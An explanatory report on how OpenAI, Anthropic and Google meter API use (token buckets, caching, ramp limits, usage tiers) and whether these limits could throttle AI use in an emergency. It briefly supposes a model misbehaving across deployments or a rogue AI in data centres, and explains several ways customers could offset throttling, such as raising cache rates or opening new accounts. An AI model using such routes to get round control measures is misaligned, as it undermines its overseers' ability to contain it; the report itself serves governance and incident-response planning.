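# Rate limits and usage tiers at commercial AI providers as a basis for emergency throttling

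## What providers meter, and what an emergency slowdown would mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell metered access to their AI models and cap each customer's use, with limits such as requests per minute, dollars per month or total usage per week. The caps exist to keep the service running and bills predictable. Researchers who study AI governance have noticed that the same caps could slow AI systems down if a model, or someone using it, became dangerous. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models after their release, counts rate limits among the controls that are deployable now, because Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already run them. Their effect in an emergency would depend on how they normally work.

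### From request to answer

A customer's software reaches a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a hospital program that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter sends the notes and an instruction to the provider's servers, which split the text into tokens. A token is the unit in which models read and write and in which providers bill, roughly a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, in its version of 27 July 2026, gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, to a token, so five hundred words of notes come to about 670 tokens. The model processes the input and produces the letter as more tokens, which the servers turn back into text. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* lists input tokens, such as those in the notes and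 instruction, and output tokens, such as those in the letter, as separate categories of use.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, while training is the long computation that produces the model. Inference occupies specialised chips in a data centre for as long as the answer takes, and most customers have no chips set aside for them. Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, runs its standard pay-as-you-go service on shared resources and reserves no capacity for its users. Under what it calls dynamic shared quota, its systems divide the available capacity among whoever is sending requests at that moment, so a hospital's letter may compete for the same machines as a student's essay and a bank's fraud report.

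Providers set rate limits to keep one customer from taking too much of the pool. A rate limit caps how much a customer may use in a set period, usually a minute. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* allowed customers in the lowest of its three standard classes 4,000 requests, 2,000,000 input tokens (about 1.5 million words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb) and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5. Such figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Ansari recorded 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute for the lowest tier that Anthropic then published, although his figures may be for a different model.

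When a request would take a customer over a limit, the provider's server refuses it and returns a 429 error. Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined this code, "Too Many Requests", for the web in general in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*. They let each server's operator decide how to identify users, how to count requests, and whether to tell the customer's software how long to wait before trying again. They also noted that sending a 429 to every excess request uses up resources, so a server under attack may do better to drop the connections.

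A provider may also refuse a request because it is short of capacity. Anthropic returns a 429 when an account has hit its own limit and a 529 when traffic across all users has overloaded the service. OpenAI's *Rate limits* (version of 26 September 2026) distinguishes 429 from 503 in the same way. Google Cloud, however, returns a 429 to customers without reserved capacity whenever resources are unavailable, regardless of how much they have used.

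In an emergency, a provider could cut use through its ordinary limits without customers having to install anything, because their software already handles 429 errors. OpenAI's official libraries, for example, automatically wait and retry these requests. Many customers could not tell the cut from normal heavy demand unless the provider told them.

### Ways of buying use

Customers buy inference in several ways, and providers meter each of them differently.

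- Pay-as-you-go: the customer's software calls the API and the provider bills each token, with no commitment on either side.
- Reserved capacity: the customer pays in advance for a guaranteed amount of throughput, which Google Cloud's *Consumption options* (version of 3 December 2026) offers for terms from one week to one year.
- Batch jobs: the customer hands over a large pile of requests and accepts a longer wait, for about half the standard price at Google Cloud.
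- Subscriptions: a person pays a flat fee for a chat or coding product and receives an allowance, such as the weekly one that TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* described in December 2026 for Google's AI Ultra plans.
- Cloud hosts: Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models on their own platforms, so that a company can use Anthropic's Claude through Google, for instance.

The categories overlap. A cloud host can sell the same model by the token, by reservation and in batches.

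### Why providers set limits

Providers are fairly open about why they limit usage. OpenAI cites protection against abuse, fair access for everyone, and control of the total load on its machines. Anthropic wants to mitigate misuse and manage capacity, and adds that limits reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly among users. Google's Gemini API page, as of 27 July 2026, lists fair usage, protection against abuse, and system performance. Google also sets separate spending limits to protect customers from unexpected charges.

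Providers also limit usage because of what it costs them to serve it, a reason these documents leave out. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that allowances for the agent Grok Bot had been suddenly tightened because the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. This is a small piece of evidence that an owner can lower limits across a whole product at will. Users called the change a rug pull, which gives an idea of how such a move is received.

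OpenAI's example of "abuse" or "misuse" is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests to overload it, though readers who come from AI safety may take the words to mean help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic does not define "abuse", but it links the low starting limits for new customers to preventing fraud and abuse. None of the three companies gives containing a catastrophe caused by its own models as a reason for its rate limits. According to Ansari, the limits are used today for billing, abuse prevention and capacity allocation.

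According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy sets out an escalation for customers who break its rules, from throttling to suspension to termination, and the company's Safeguards Team applies it. So at least one provider already slows customers down for safety reasons, one account at a time. An emergency slowdown would differ in affecting thousands of customers at once, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

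Ansari argues for using limits in this larger way because "changing quotas changes the deployable inference budget without requiring new infrastructure." That seems right about the technology. However, his rating of "currently deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. In a separate assessment of how well each control would withstand an adversary, he finds rate limits adequate against ordinary users with few resources but only partly effective against a state that runs its own servers. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

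Providers have left themselves room to lower their rate limits. Anthropic describes its limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", and Google does not guarantee its specified limits either. A pay-as-you-go customer whose limit was halved overnight would have little basis in these documents for a complaint. Customers with reserved capacity would have a stronger basis, because they have paid for a guarantee.

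### What emergency throttling is

Emergency throttling means cutting how much AI systems may be used, without switching them off, to contain a danger. The danger might be a model that misbehaves across many deployments at once, or a criminal group that runs thousands of automated agents through accounts the provider has not yet identified.

Throttling is one of several measures available to providers and governments, and in practice people confuse them. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts them by what the provider restricts. Blocking a user ends access for a particular person or group without affecting anyone else, which works when the provider knows whom to block. Withdrawing a model removes it for all customers while the provider's other models stay available; the suspension of Claude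 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest real case. Powering down means cutting the electricity to the part of the data centre where the model runs. Access frequency limits, which include throttling, keep the model available but reduce the number of prompts, calls, users or applications it serves.

Throttling also applies regardless of content. It reduces the number of answers, but each answer that gets through is as capable as before. O'Brien and colleagues recommend frequency limits where the harm grows with volume, as with the mass production of misinformation, and output filters where a few answers could do the damage, as with the design of a dangerous pathogen. If one reply contains the recipe, halving the number of replies offers little protection. But a cut directly slows a campaign that needs a million messages or a month of continuous hacking by agents, and it gives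 investigators time to find out who is behind it.

The main reason to restrict a service partially rather than shut it down is that many people now depend on these systems. O'Brien and colleagues judge that a shutdown is more likely than targeted restrictions to break customers' applications, and that in certain industries this could cause loss of life or serious economic harm. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters could have doctors write them instead, but one that relies on a model for triage might have no quick substitute. The 2023 proposal would therefore cut prompts per hour while sparing emergency services and energy companies.

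More drastic measures look simpler, but they could do serious harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers authorities shutting down a data centre that hosts a rogue AI or a large cyberattack, and rates this as "relatively technically straightforward" so long as the AI systems are confined to data centres. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the most extreme class of containment is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, to be chosen only when the threat is worse than the "near certain catastrophic cost" of the shutdown. That class goes well beyond switching off AI servers, so the harm it would cause is an upper bound for the harm from a shutdown that a provider could carry out alone.

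Providers are also more likely to act if the action disrupts customers less than a shutdown would. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more as their models become embedded in other products, and that a cautious company will lose customers to a less cautious one. A provider unsure whether an alarm is real might accept a 50 per cent cut in usage for an afternoon but not an outage. However, a partial cut lets the danger continue, though more slowly, and may let decision-makers put off a shutdown they ought to order. Throttling is therefore most useful early in an incident, while the facts are unclear and the harm still depends on the volume of use.

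### Four tests for a control

Whether a limit would work for emergency throttling depends on how much usage it covers, how precisely the provider can target it, how quickly it takes effect, and who can adjust it.

Reach is the share of total use that falls when someone tightens the control, and it can be small. If a customer may send 2,000,000 tokens a minute but sends only 200,000, halving the limit changes nothing. Use can also count toward a different limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set separate limits for batch jobs, so cutting the ordinary per-minute limits would not affect those jobs.

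The aim is to be able to slow some use and spare the rest. Providers can usually distinguish between models and between customers, but they know much less about the people who use their models through a customer. OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not individual users. If the hospital buys its letter-writing program from a software company, the provider has only the software company's account, and slowing it slows the hospital along with every other client. O'Brien and colleagues note that identifying such indirect users may require the companies in between to check identities and share data.

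The speed of a throttle depends on how long the provider takes to decide and how long use then takes to drop. O'Brien and colleagues would trigger some restrictions automatically, where a failure unfolds too quickly for people to respond, and keep manual triggers for cases that need deliberation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* advises against automatic circuit-breakers for its most extreme class of measures because a false alarm would be so damaging. A false alarm that slows customers for an hour does far less harm, so a throttle is a better candidate for an automatic trigger than a shutdown.

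Several parties may control the limits on a model's use. The provider sets a ceiling for each customer, and customers can set lower ones for parts of their own organisation, as Anthropic allows for each workspace. A cloud host that sells the model may also meter its use separately. Ansari records that Amazon publishes quotas by region and by model for Bedrock, its platform for hosted models. If a developer lowered the limits on its own API, Amazon's would not automatically fall.

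## How request and token limits work

If a provider cut a limit such as 2,000,000 input tokens a minute in an emergency, the drop in use would depend on which tokens the provider counts, when it counts them, and how much unused allowance a customer may save up. These rules differ between companies.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its API limits with a token bucket. The method comes from computer networking, and the "tokens" in its name have nothing to do with units of text. Each customer has an allowance that refills at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum, the capacity. When a request arrives, the server works out how much the allowance has grown since the last request, caps the result at the capacity, and compares it with the cost of the new request. If the allowance covers the cost, the server subtracts the cost and passes the request on to the model:

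allowance = min(capacity, old allowance + refill rate × time) − cost of the request

If the allowance does not cover the cost, the server returns a 429 error and, in the basic version of the method, subtracts nothing.

A limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute (ITPM) refills the bucket at about 33,333 tokens a second. If the bucket holds one minute's allowance, a hospital group that starts with a full bucket and sends a burst of requests totaling 1,500,000 tokens has 500,000 left. Six seconds later the bucket holds 700,000, so the server refuses at least part of a second burst of 900,000. If the group had waited another six seconds to send the second burst, all of it would have passed and left the bucket empty.

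The refill rate limits sustained use, and the capacity limits bursts. Over any period, a customer can use at most the capacity plus whatever is added during that time. Starting with a full bucket, the hospital group could send 122,000,000 tokens in an hour, less than 2 per cent of which would already be in the bucket at the start. In a single second, nearly all the tokens it could send would already be in the bucket.

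Some limits instead reset at a fixed time. Google resets its daily request limits for the Gemini API at midnight Pacific time, according to its page of 27 July 2026, so a customer can use a full day's requests just before midnight and another day's just after. Fixed resets would also make a daily limit awkward to use in an emergency. If Google halved the limit at 11 p.m., a customer that had already used its requests for the day would get a fresh allowance an hour later, during the incident.

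OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish per-minute limits but not the size of the bucket. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* (12 November 2026) gives the same warning. In that case, the bucket's capacity would be closer to one second's use than one minute's.

OpenAI does not name its rate-limiting algorithm. One sample in its documentation of 24 November 2026 shows a project with a limit of 60,000 tokens, 57,000 remaining and three seconds until the limit resets, which fits a bucket that refills at 1,000 tokens a second and holds a minute's use. Another sample in the same list shows a customer with 149,984 of 150,000 tokens remaining and six minutes until the reset, which does not fit such a bucket, so the samples are weak evidence of which algorithm OpenAI uses.

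### What happens to the stored allowance

The bucket's size matters most in the first minutes after a cut. Suppose a provider lowers a customer's limit from 2,000,000 ITPM to 200,000, and the customer's full bucket holds one minute's use at the old rate. If the provider changes only the refill rate, the customer keeps the 2,000,000 stored tokens, which is ten minutes' use at the new rate.

A customer using tokens at the maximum rate of 2,000,000 a minute would empty the bucket in about 67 seconds, because it would refill at only 200,000 a minute. After that, the customer would drop to the new rate. Over the first ten minutes it could use 4,000,000 tokens, twice what the new limit implies. The excess hardly matters in an incident that lasts for hours, but it could matter if an automated attack does its damage in the first minute.

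A provider can remove the surplus by lowering the capacity along with the refill rate, because the update rule caps the allowance at the capacity when the next request arrives. A customer would then have at most 200,000 tokens stored. The provider could also empty every bucket, but it would then refuse almost all requests for the first few seconds, including those from hospitals.

In a strict token bucket, a request larger than the bucket's capacity can never pass, however long the customer waits. On 1 December 2026 the limit for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's lowest standard class was 500,000 input tokens per minute. After a 90 per cent cut, a bucket holding one minute's use would contain at most 50,000 tokens, and the server would refuse a 60,000-token patient record every time. A deep cut would therefore block long documents while only slowing short questions, unless the provider let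 large requests take the allowance below zero. Anyone preparing reduced limits in advance would need to check them against the longest requests that essential customers send.

### What each provider counts

The three companies measure use in different units. The table gives their published rules for ordinary API traffic and for batch jobs.

| | OpenAI (24 November 2026) | Anthropic (1 December 2026) | Google, Gemini API (27 July 2026) |
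|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Per minute and per day | Per minute | Per minute and per day |
| Tokens | One combined limit per minute; also per day | Separate input and output limits per minute | Input per minute; per day for some models |
| Output | Partly, through the length the customer allows for the answer | As the model produces it | Not among the three usual limits |
| Level | Organisation and project | Organisation, with optional lower limits for workspaces | Project |
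| Batch queue | Input tokens waiting, for each model | Requests waiting, across all models | Tokens waiting, for each model |

A customer is cut off at whichever limit it reaches first. OpenAI gives the example of a customer with limits of 20 requests a minute (RPM) and 150,000 tokens a minute (TPM). Twenty short requests within a minute use up the request limit and leave most of the token limit unused.

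A provider could therefore cut the wrong limit and achieve nothing. In Anthropic's lowest standard class, Claude Opus 5.5 is limited to 4,000 requests and 2,000,000 input tokens a minute, so a customer whose requests average 500 input tokens would reach both limits at the same time. A coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and test software over many steps, might send 50,000 new tokens with each request. It would reach the token limit after 40 requests, or 1 per cent of its request limit, so Anthropic could cut the request limit by 90 per cent without slowing it. A program that sends very short prompts and asks for one-word answers would instead run out of requests long before it ran out of tokens. An emergency cut should lower all the limits together unless the provider knows which one constrains the use it wants to slow.

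Daily token limits can be much tighter than per-minute limits. One set of Anthropic's limits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, allowed 20,000 tokens a minute and 300,000 a day. A customer using the full per-minute limit would have reached the daily limit in 15 minutes. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the daily limit came to about 208 tokens a minute, roughly 1 per cent of the per-minute limit. Anthropic's current rate limits page lists no daily token limit.

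A daily limit would contain a slow, persistent campaign that stays well below the per-minute limit. It would also cut off a legitimate customer who used the whole allowance in the morning and needed the model in the afternoon.

Google also limits spending over short periods. Its page of 27 July 2026 sets a limit of $10 per rolling ten minutes for the lowest paid tier and $200 for the two tiers above it. These limits apply only to some accounts, depending on their billing history. Because prices differ by model and type of token, a dollar limit slows expensive use sooner than cheap use. That could suit an emergency in which the most capable models are also the most expensive, but it would do little about a harmful campaign run on a small, cheap model.

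### When the provider counts the answer

The length of an answer is unknown when the request arrives. Customers can set a maximum, traditionally with the max_tokens setting, but most answers end before reaching it.

OpenAI counts a request against the token limit before processing it, using the larger of max_tokens and an estimate of the request's tokens based on its length in characters. If a customer sends a 1,000-token prompt, sets max_tokens to 8,000 and receives a 500-token answer, OpenAI counts 8,000 tokens against the limit, although the model read and wrote only 1,500.

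Anthropic estimates the input tokens when the request arrives and corrects the estimate during processing. It counts output tokens against a separate limit, output tokens per minute (OTPM), as the model produces them. The same customer would use 1,000 tokens of its input allowance and 500 of its output allowance. Anthropic says a high max_tokens setting does not affect the output limit.

OpenAI's rule lets some customers offset part of a cut in their limit. With a limit of 1,000,000 TPM, the customer above can send 125 requests a minute at 8,000 tokens each. If OpenAI cut the limit to 100,000, the customer could send only 12. But if it lowered max_tokens to 1,000, so that each request counted as 1,000 tokens, it could send 100 a minute. That would restore its traffic to 80 per cent of the earlier level without shortening any answers.

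The amount of this slack depends on how far above their needs customers set max_tokens, which OpenAI does not publish. It does list unnecessarily high max_tokens settings among the causes of rate-limit errors, which suggests that they are fairly common. Reasoning models leave less slack because the intermediate steps they write before answering count toward max_tokens, so a customer who sets it too low may get no usable answer.

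Anthropic's separate limits for input and output tokens would allow a more selective cut. In its standard classes, the output limit is one fifth of the input limit for every model listed on 1 December 2026, but the method does not require that ratio. A provider worried about mass-produced misinformation could lower output limits sharply and leave input limits alone. This would affect a hospital that asks for one-paragraph summaries of long records much less than an operation that turns one-line prompts into thousands of articles. OpenAI could not make the same distinction as cleanly with a single combined limit.

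### Shared limits and batch queues

Providers often put several models under one limit. In OpenAI's example, every call to any model in a group counts toward a shared limit of 3,500,000 tokens per minute. At Anthropic, according to its page of 1 December 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one limit, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 share a limit, and Fable 5.2 has a separate one.

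Sharing a limit across models affects how precisely a provider could slow one of them. Anthropic's *List Organization Rate Limits* describes one entry for each "rate-limit group", which covers either a model family or another category of service such as batches or files. If Opus 4.8 misbehaved, lowering its group's limit would also slow customers on Opus 4.5, unless Anthropic first split the group.

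A provider can throttle a model more easily on its own if the model has a separate limit, but customers can switch to other models. On 1 December 2026, a customer in Anthropic's lowest standard class had ten separate input limits for standard models, totalling 17,000,000 tokens a minute. If Anthropic cut the Opus 5.5 limit by 90 per cent, the customer would lose 1,800,000 tokens a minute but could send its work to Opus 5, which has the same token limits. That would be a good outcome if the danger came from a flaw in Opus 5.5 alone, but if it came from a person using the model, Anthropic would have to lower the limits on similar models too.

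Batch queue limits, unlike the others, cap the amount of work waiting rather than the speed at which the provider does it. OpenAI counts the input tokens in a customer's pending jobs and stops counting a job's tokens once it is complete. Google does much the same. On 27 July 2026, its ceiling for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 5,000,000 waiting tokens in the lowest paid class and 1,000,000,000 in the highest.

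Anthropic limits the number of waiting requests, whatever their length. On 1 December 2026, the limit in its lowest standard class was 200,000. A full queue would hold 200 million input tokens if each request had 1,000, and 10 billion if each had 50,000. A provider that lowered its queue limit would stop customers from adding work, but to slow the jobs already in the queue, it would have to delay them itself.

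### Input read from the cache

Much of what customers send to a model repeats what they just sent. An agent, for instance, usually resends its instructions and the whole history of its work at every step. Prompt caching saves the provider from processing the repeated part again. According to OpenAI's documentation of 23 November 2026, the provider stores the intermediate states that the model calculates as it reads a prompt, then reuses them when a later prompt begins in exactly the same way.

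OpenAI counts cached input toward a customer's tokens-per-minute limit. By default, Anthropic counts new input and input written to the cache, but not input read from it. If L is the limit on input tokens per minute and h is the share of input read from the cache, an Anthropic customer can send L ÷ (1 − h) input tokens per minute in total. In Anthropic's own example, a customer with a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute and a cache rate of 80 per cent can send 10,000,000 tokens a minute.

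Now suppose that Anthropic cuts the limit by 90 per cent, to 200,000.

| Share of input read from cache | Total input before the cut, per minute | Total input after the cut, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 95% | 40,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 98% | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

A customer whose cache rate stays at 80 per cent drops from 10,000,000 tokens to 1,000,000, as the provider intended. A customer that responds by raising its cache rate to 95 per cent drops only to 4,000,000, a cut of 60 per cent. At 98 per cent, it would still get 10,000,000 tokens.

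Cache rates this high are realistic for some uses. OpenAI describes one example deployment, a program that grades conversations against a fixed set of rules, with a rate of about 70 per cent, and another, an agent that works over many turns, with a rate above 90 per cent. It presents both as possible outcomes, not typical ones. Longer sessions also tend to have higher cache rates. If an agent adds the same amount of text at every step and reads everything earlier from the cache, its cache rate at the twentieth step is 95 per cent.

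The total can exaggerate how much a customer gains, however. An agent that already caches everything it can has no way to offset a cut through more caching, because the new text at each step still counts towards the limit. If Anthropic cut its input limit by 90 per cent and that limit was what constrained the agent, the agent would take 90 per cent fewer steps. Only customers who currently send repeated text without caching it could avoid part of the cut, and many heavy users will already be caching because it is cheaper.

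Customers can offset part of a cut to the input limit by caching more of their input, but cutting the output limit too would restrict them further, because caching does not reduce output tokens. For example, a customer whose requests each contain 50,000 input tokens, 80 per cent of them cached, can make 200 requests a minute under a limit of 2,000,000 ITPM. After a 90 per cent cut to the input limit, it can make 20, or 80 if it raises its cache rate to 95 per cent. If each request produces 1,000 output tokens, those 80 requests would produce 80,000. If Anthropic also cut the output limit by 90 per cent, from 400,000 tokens a minute to 40,000, the customer could make only 40 requests a minute.

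Anthropic could instead start counting cached input toward the limit during an emergency. For the customer with an 80 per cent cache rate, this would reduce total input from 10,000,000 tokens a minute to 2,000,000 without changing the published limit. It would affect long-running agents most and people who ask single questions very little. A provider would need to build and test the new counting rule beforehand, whereas it could lower a limit with its existing system.

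Groq, which runs openly available models on its own chips, takes a middle course. According to its *Prompt caching* documentation, cached tokens ultimately do not count toward the limit, but Groq credits them only after it has processed the request. Customers who send many large requests at the same time can therefore still hit the limit. Under an emergency cut, this rule would restrain a sudden surge of parallel agents more than Anthropic's rule would, while a single agent working step by step would still benefit from its cache.

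### What a customer's software sees

An API returns each answer with headers, which are short labelled fields for software to read. Anthropic's headers give the limit it is enforcing, the amount remaining and when the allowance will be full again, with separate figures for requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI's headers can include similar figures for requests and tokens. When either company refuses a request, it can also send a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait.

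A customer whose engineers record these fields could see an emergency cut in the next response it received, without any announcement. Customers' software can also look up the current limits through Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*. Anthropic suggests using it to keep gateways, the servers through which a large company routes its staff's requests, up to date. A hospital with such a gateway could respond to a cut by sending triage requests first and holding back discharge letters. Without one, it would find out when requests began to fail, and it could not choose which ones.

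The error messages give less help. A 429 error can mean several things, and the providers separate them with more specific codes:

- Anthropic uses "ramp_limit_exceeded" for use that has grown too quickly and "enforced_spend_limit_reached" for a customer that has hit its monthly spending cap.
- OpenAI uses "slow_down" for traffic that has grown too quickly, and has separate codes for an empty prepaid balance and for limits on spending or usage.
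- Google returns "RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED" when a customer hits its limit on spending over ten minutes.

None of these codes means that the provider has deliberately lowered a limit to contain a danger. If the provider did so and returned an ordinary rate-limit error, client software would wait and retry as usual, which is mostly what the provider would want. If it sent a billing code by mistake, software that follows the documentation would stop retrying and ask a person to add money.

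Adding an emergency code looks feasible, since providers already revise their error codes. The 25 August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Error codes* listed "Slow Down" under the 503 error for an unavailable service. By 26 September, OpenAI had moved it to 429 and was advising customers to support both versions temporarily. An emergency code would be of little use without similar notice, so a provider would have to publish it before any emergency.

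OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, so after a limit is cut, a customer whose software keeps resending refused requests may get even less than the reduced limit allows.

### Limits on growth

Providers also cap how quickly a customer's use may rise. Anthropic began to publish a formula for this only recently. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic warned customers about "acceleration limits" after a sharp increase in usage, and gave no details. By 1 December it had renamed them ramp limits and explained that a customer may go one step above its highest per-minute use in the recent past. The limit rises as the customer's successful use grows, stops at the ordinary rate limit, comes back down after a quieter period, and never drops below a starting amount. In the same notation as the bucket:

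ramp limit = min(rate limit, max(starting amount, recent peak + step))

Anthropic counts input and output separately here too. The step size and starting amount vary by model, and Anthropic says both can change.

If Anthropic set the step to zero, each customer could use no more than its own recent peak, which would freeze use at about its present level. Customers with steady use would not be affected, but a criminal group with an established account could not expand from ten agents to a thousand on it.

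Headroom, the gap between a customer's limit and its actual use, would matter much less under a freeze than under an ordinary cut in limits. A freeze would hold a customer that never uses more than 200,000 input tokens per minute to that level, however high its limit. Under Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* (30 July 2026), customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, so customers well below that point are normal.

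Under such a freeze, every customer, including newly opened accounts, would still have the starting amount, so an attacker could increase usage by opening more accounts unless Anthropic lowered that amount as well. Cache reads and batch jobs would also escape the freeze, because they do not count toward the ramp limit. The freeze would tighten over time, since a customer's ceiling would fall to its evening level once a busy afternoon dropped out of the "recent past". An office might then be unable to return to normal usage the next morning. How soon this happened would depend on how far back Anthropic looks, which it does not disclose.

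OpenAI describes its ramp limit as a rule of thumb. Once a customer's traffic reaches 1,000,000 input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing it by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. The exact threshold varies with the model and traffic conditions, and a customer can reach the ramp limit while still well within its ordinary limits.

This pace matters most when an emergency ends. Suppose OpenAI has cut a customer from 10,000,000 input tokens a minute to 1,000,000 and then restores the old limit. If the customer increases its use by half every 15 minutes, it is back at 10,000,000 after about 90 minutes. In that time it sends about 312,000,000 tokens instead of 900,000,000, a loss of about 59 minutes of normal use. A large customer could therefore lose more than an hour of normal use to a false alarm that lasted ten minutes.

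Anthropic's formula adds a fixed step each minute instead of a percentage, so the speed of recovery would depend on the size of the step. To climb from 200,000 to 2,000,000 ITPM in the same 90 minutes, a customer would need a step of 20,000 tokens. After a brief cut, the customer could return to its former level at once if its old peak still counted as recent when Anthropic lifted the cut.

A provider could shorten the recovery by suspending ramp limits when it restores the old rate limits. But thousands of customers with a backlog of refused work might then return in the same minute, and OpenAI limits traffic growth because sudden increases affect the reliability of its service. Restoring customers in groups, starting with hospitals and other essential services, would probably be safer.

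## Usage tiers and monthly spending caps

A customer's rate limits depend on its usage tier, which the provider assigns mostly according to how much the customer has paid. The tier also sets a monthly cap on the customer's API spending. Tiers matter in an emergency because changing a tier's limits changes them for every customer in it.

### How customers reach each tier

The table lists each company's tiers with a sample limit for one leading model: GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at Google. The sample limits measure different things, so they are useful for comparing tiers within a company but are little help in judging which company is more generous.

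| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending cap | Sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 24 November 2026** | | | All tokens per minute |
| Free | Be in a permitted country | $100 | None listed |
| Build | Buy $5 of credits in total | $500 | 1,000,000 |
| Launch | Buy $100 | $5,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Grow | Buy $500 | $200,000 | 40,000,000 |
| **Anthropic, 1 December 2026** | | | New input tokens per minute |
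| Evaluation | New or little-used account | None listed | Below Start |
| Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 500,000 |
| Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Custom | Agreement with Anthropic's staff | None | By agreement |
| **Google, 27 July 2026** | | | Tokens waiting in batch jobs |
| Free | Active project or free trial | None listed | None listed |
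| Tier 1 | Link a billing account | $250 | 5,000,000 |
| Tier 2 | Pay $100, then 3 days from first payment | $2,000 | 500,000,000 |
| Tier 3 | Pay $1,000, then 30 days from first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

OpenAI counts credits toward a customer's usage tier when the customer buys them, and its rules list no waiting period. As written, the rules would let a new customer reach the top tier by buying $500 of credits before sending any requests.

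Anthropic does not publish spending amounts for its tiers. It automatically places each organisation in a tier and moves it to higher tiers over time. Its three tables of limits are not labelled with tier names, so the figures above are based on the assumption that the tables are in order from Start to Scale.

Google bases its tiers on spending and time, and spending on any Google Cloud service counts. A company that has paid for online storage for years could therefore qualify for Tier 3 without ever having used Gemini. Google upgrades customers automatically but says it may, in rare cases, refuse an upgrade after a review. It shows per-minute limits only to customers who sign in to AI Studio, its developer console, so the table gives batch limits instead. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison put the top tier's limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8,000,000 tokens a minute.

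### Whole tiers changed at once in 2026

All three companies rewrote their tiers in 2026, starting with Google. On 16 March, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that Google was lowering the sums needed for higher tiers and making upgrades automatic. Tier 2 required more than $250 and at least 30 days in July 2025, but $100 and three days by July 2026. Google also raised Tier 2's ten-minute spending limit from $50 in its rules of 23 May to $200 by 27 July.

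In its March announcement, Google also imposed a new "maximum monthly spend limit" on every paid tier at once. The limit applies across the customer's whole billing account and is separate from any cap that customers set for themselves.

In May, Anthropic raised its API limits for Claude Opus models and announced a deal for more than 300 megawatts of new computing capacity (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). For customers in Tier 1, then the lowest paid tier, the input token limit rose to sixteen times its old level and the output token limit to ten times, according to 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*.

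Anthropic then replaced its numbered tiers with named ones. Its help page still described tiers running up to Tier 4 on 26 June, but by 30 July the tiers were Start, Build and Scale, with Custom for customers who negotiate. The limits have also risen substantially. Willison recorded 2,000,000 input and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Anthropic's top tier in September 2025. On 1 December 2026 the Start tier had the same limits on Claude Opus 5.5.

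OpenAI cut its paid tiers from five to three on 6 October, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The effect on customers depended on how much they had already paid. The table compares the tiers published on 26 September with the new ones. The earlier token limits for GPT-6 Astra come from the 6 September version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the later ones from the version published by 24 October.

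| Total paid | Old tier: tokens per minute, monthly cap | New tier: tokens per minute, monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Tier 1: 500,000, $100 | Build: 1,000,000, $500 |
| $50 | Tier 2: 1,000,000, $500 | Build: 1,000,000, $500 |
| $100 | Tier 3: 2,000,000, $1,000 | Launch: 4,000,000, $5,000 |
| $250 | Tier 4: 4,000,000, $5,000 | Launch: 4,000,000, $5,000 |
| $500 | Tier 4: 4,000,000, $5,000 | Grow: 40,000,000, $200,000 |
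| $1,000 | Tier 5: 40,000,000, $200,000 | Grow: 40,000,000, $200,000 |

No customer's limits on Astra fell. A customer that had paid $500 gained the most, with ten times the tokens per minute and forty times the monthly spending cap.

These changes are good evidence that a provider can change the limits for a whole class of customers without the customers having to do anything. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency, because nearly all of them, apart from Google's new caps, loosened limits, and the companies had time to plan them. Lowering a limit should be technically easier than raising one, since it needs no extra machines, but it would draw far more complaints.

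### What a tier records

An account's tier depends on how much the customer has paid and, at some companies, on the account's age and standing. Google says its higher tiers depend on cumulative spending and account age. Anthropic also considers usage history. None of the three companies publishes a rule based on who the end users are, what they use the model for, or how badly an interruption would hurt them.

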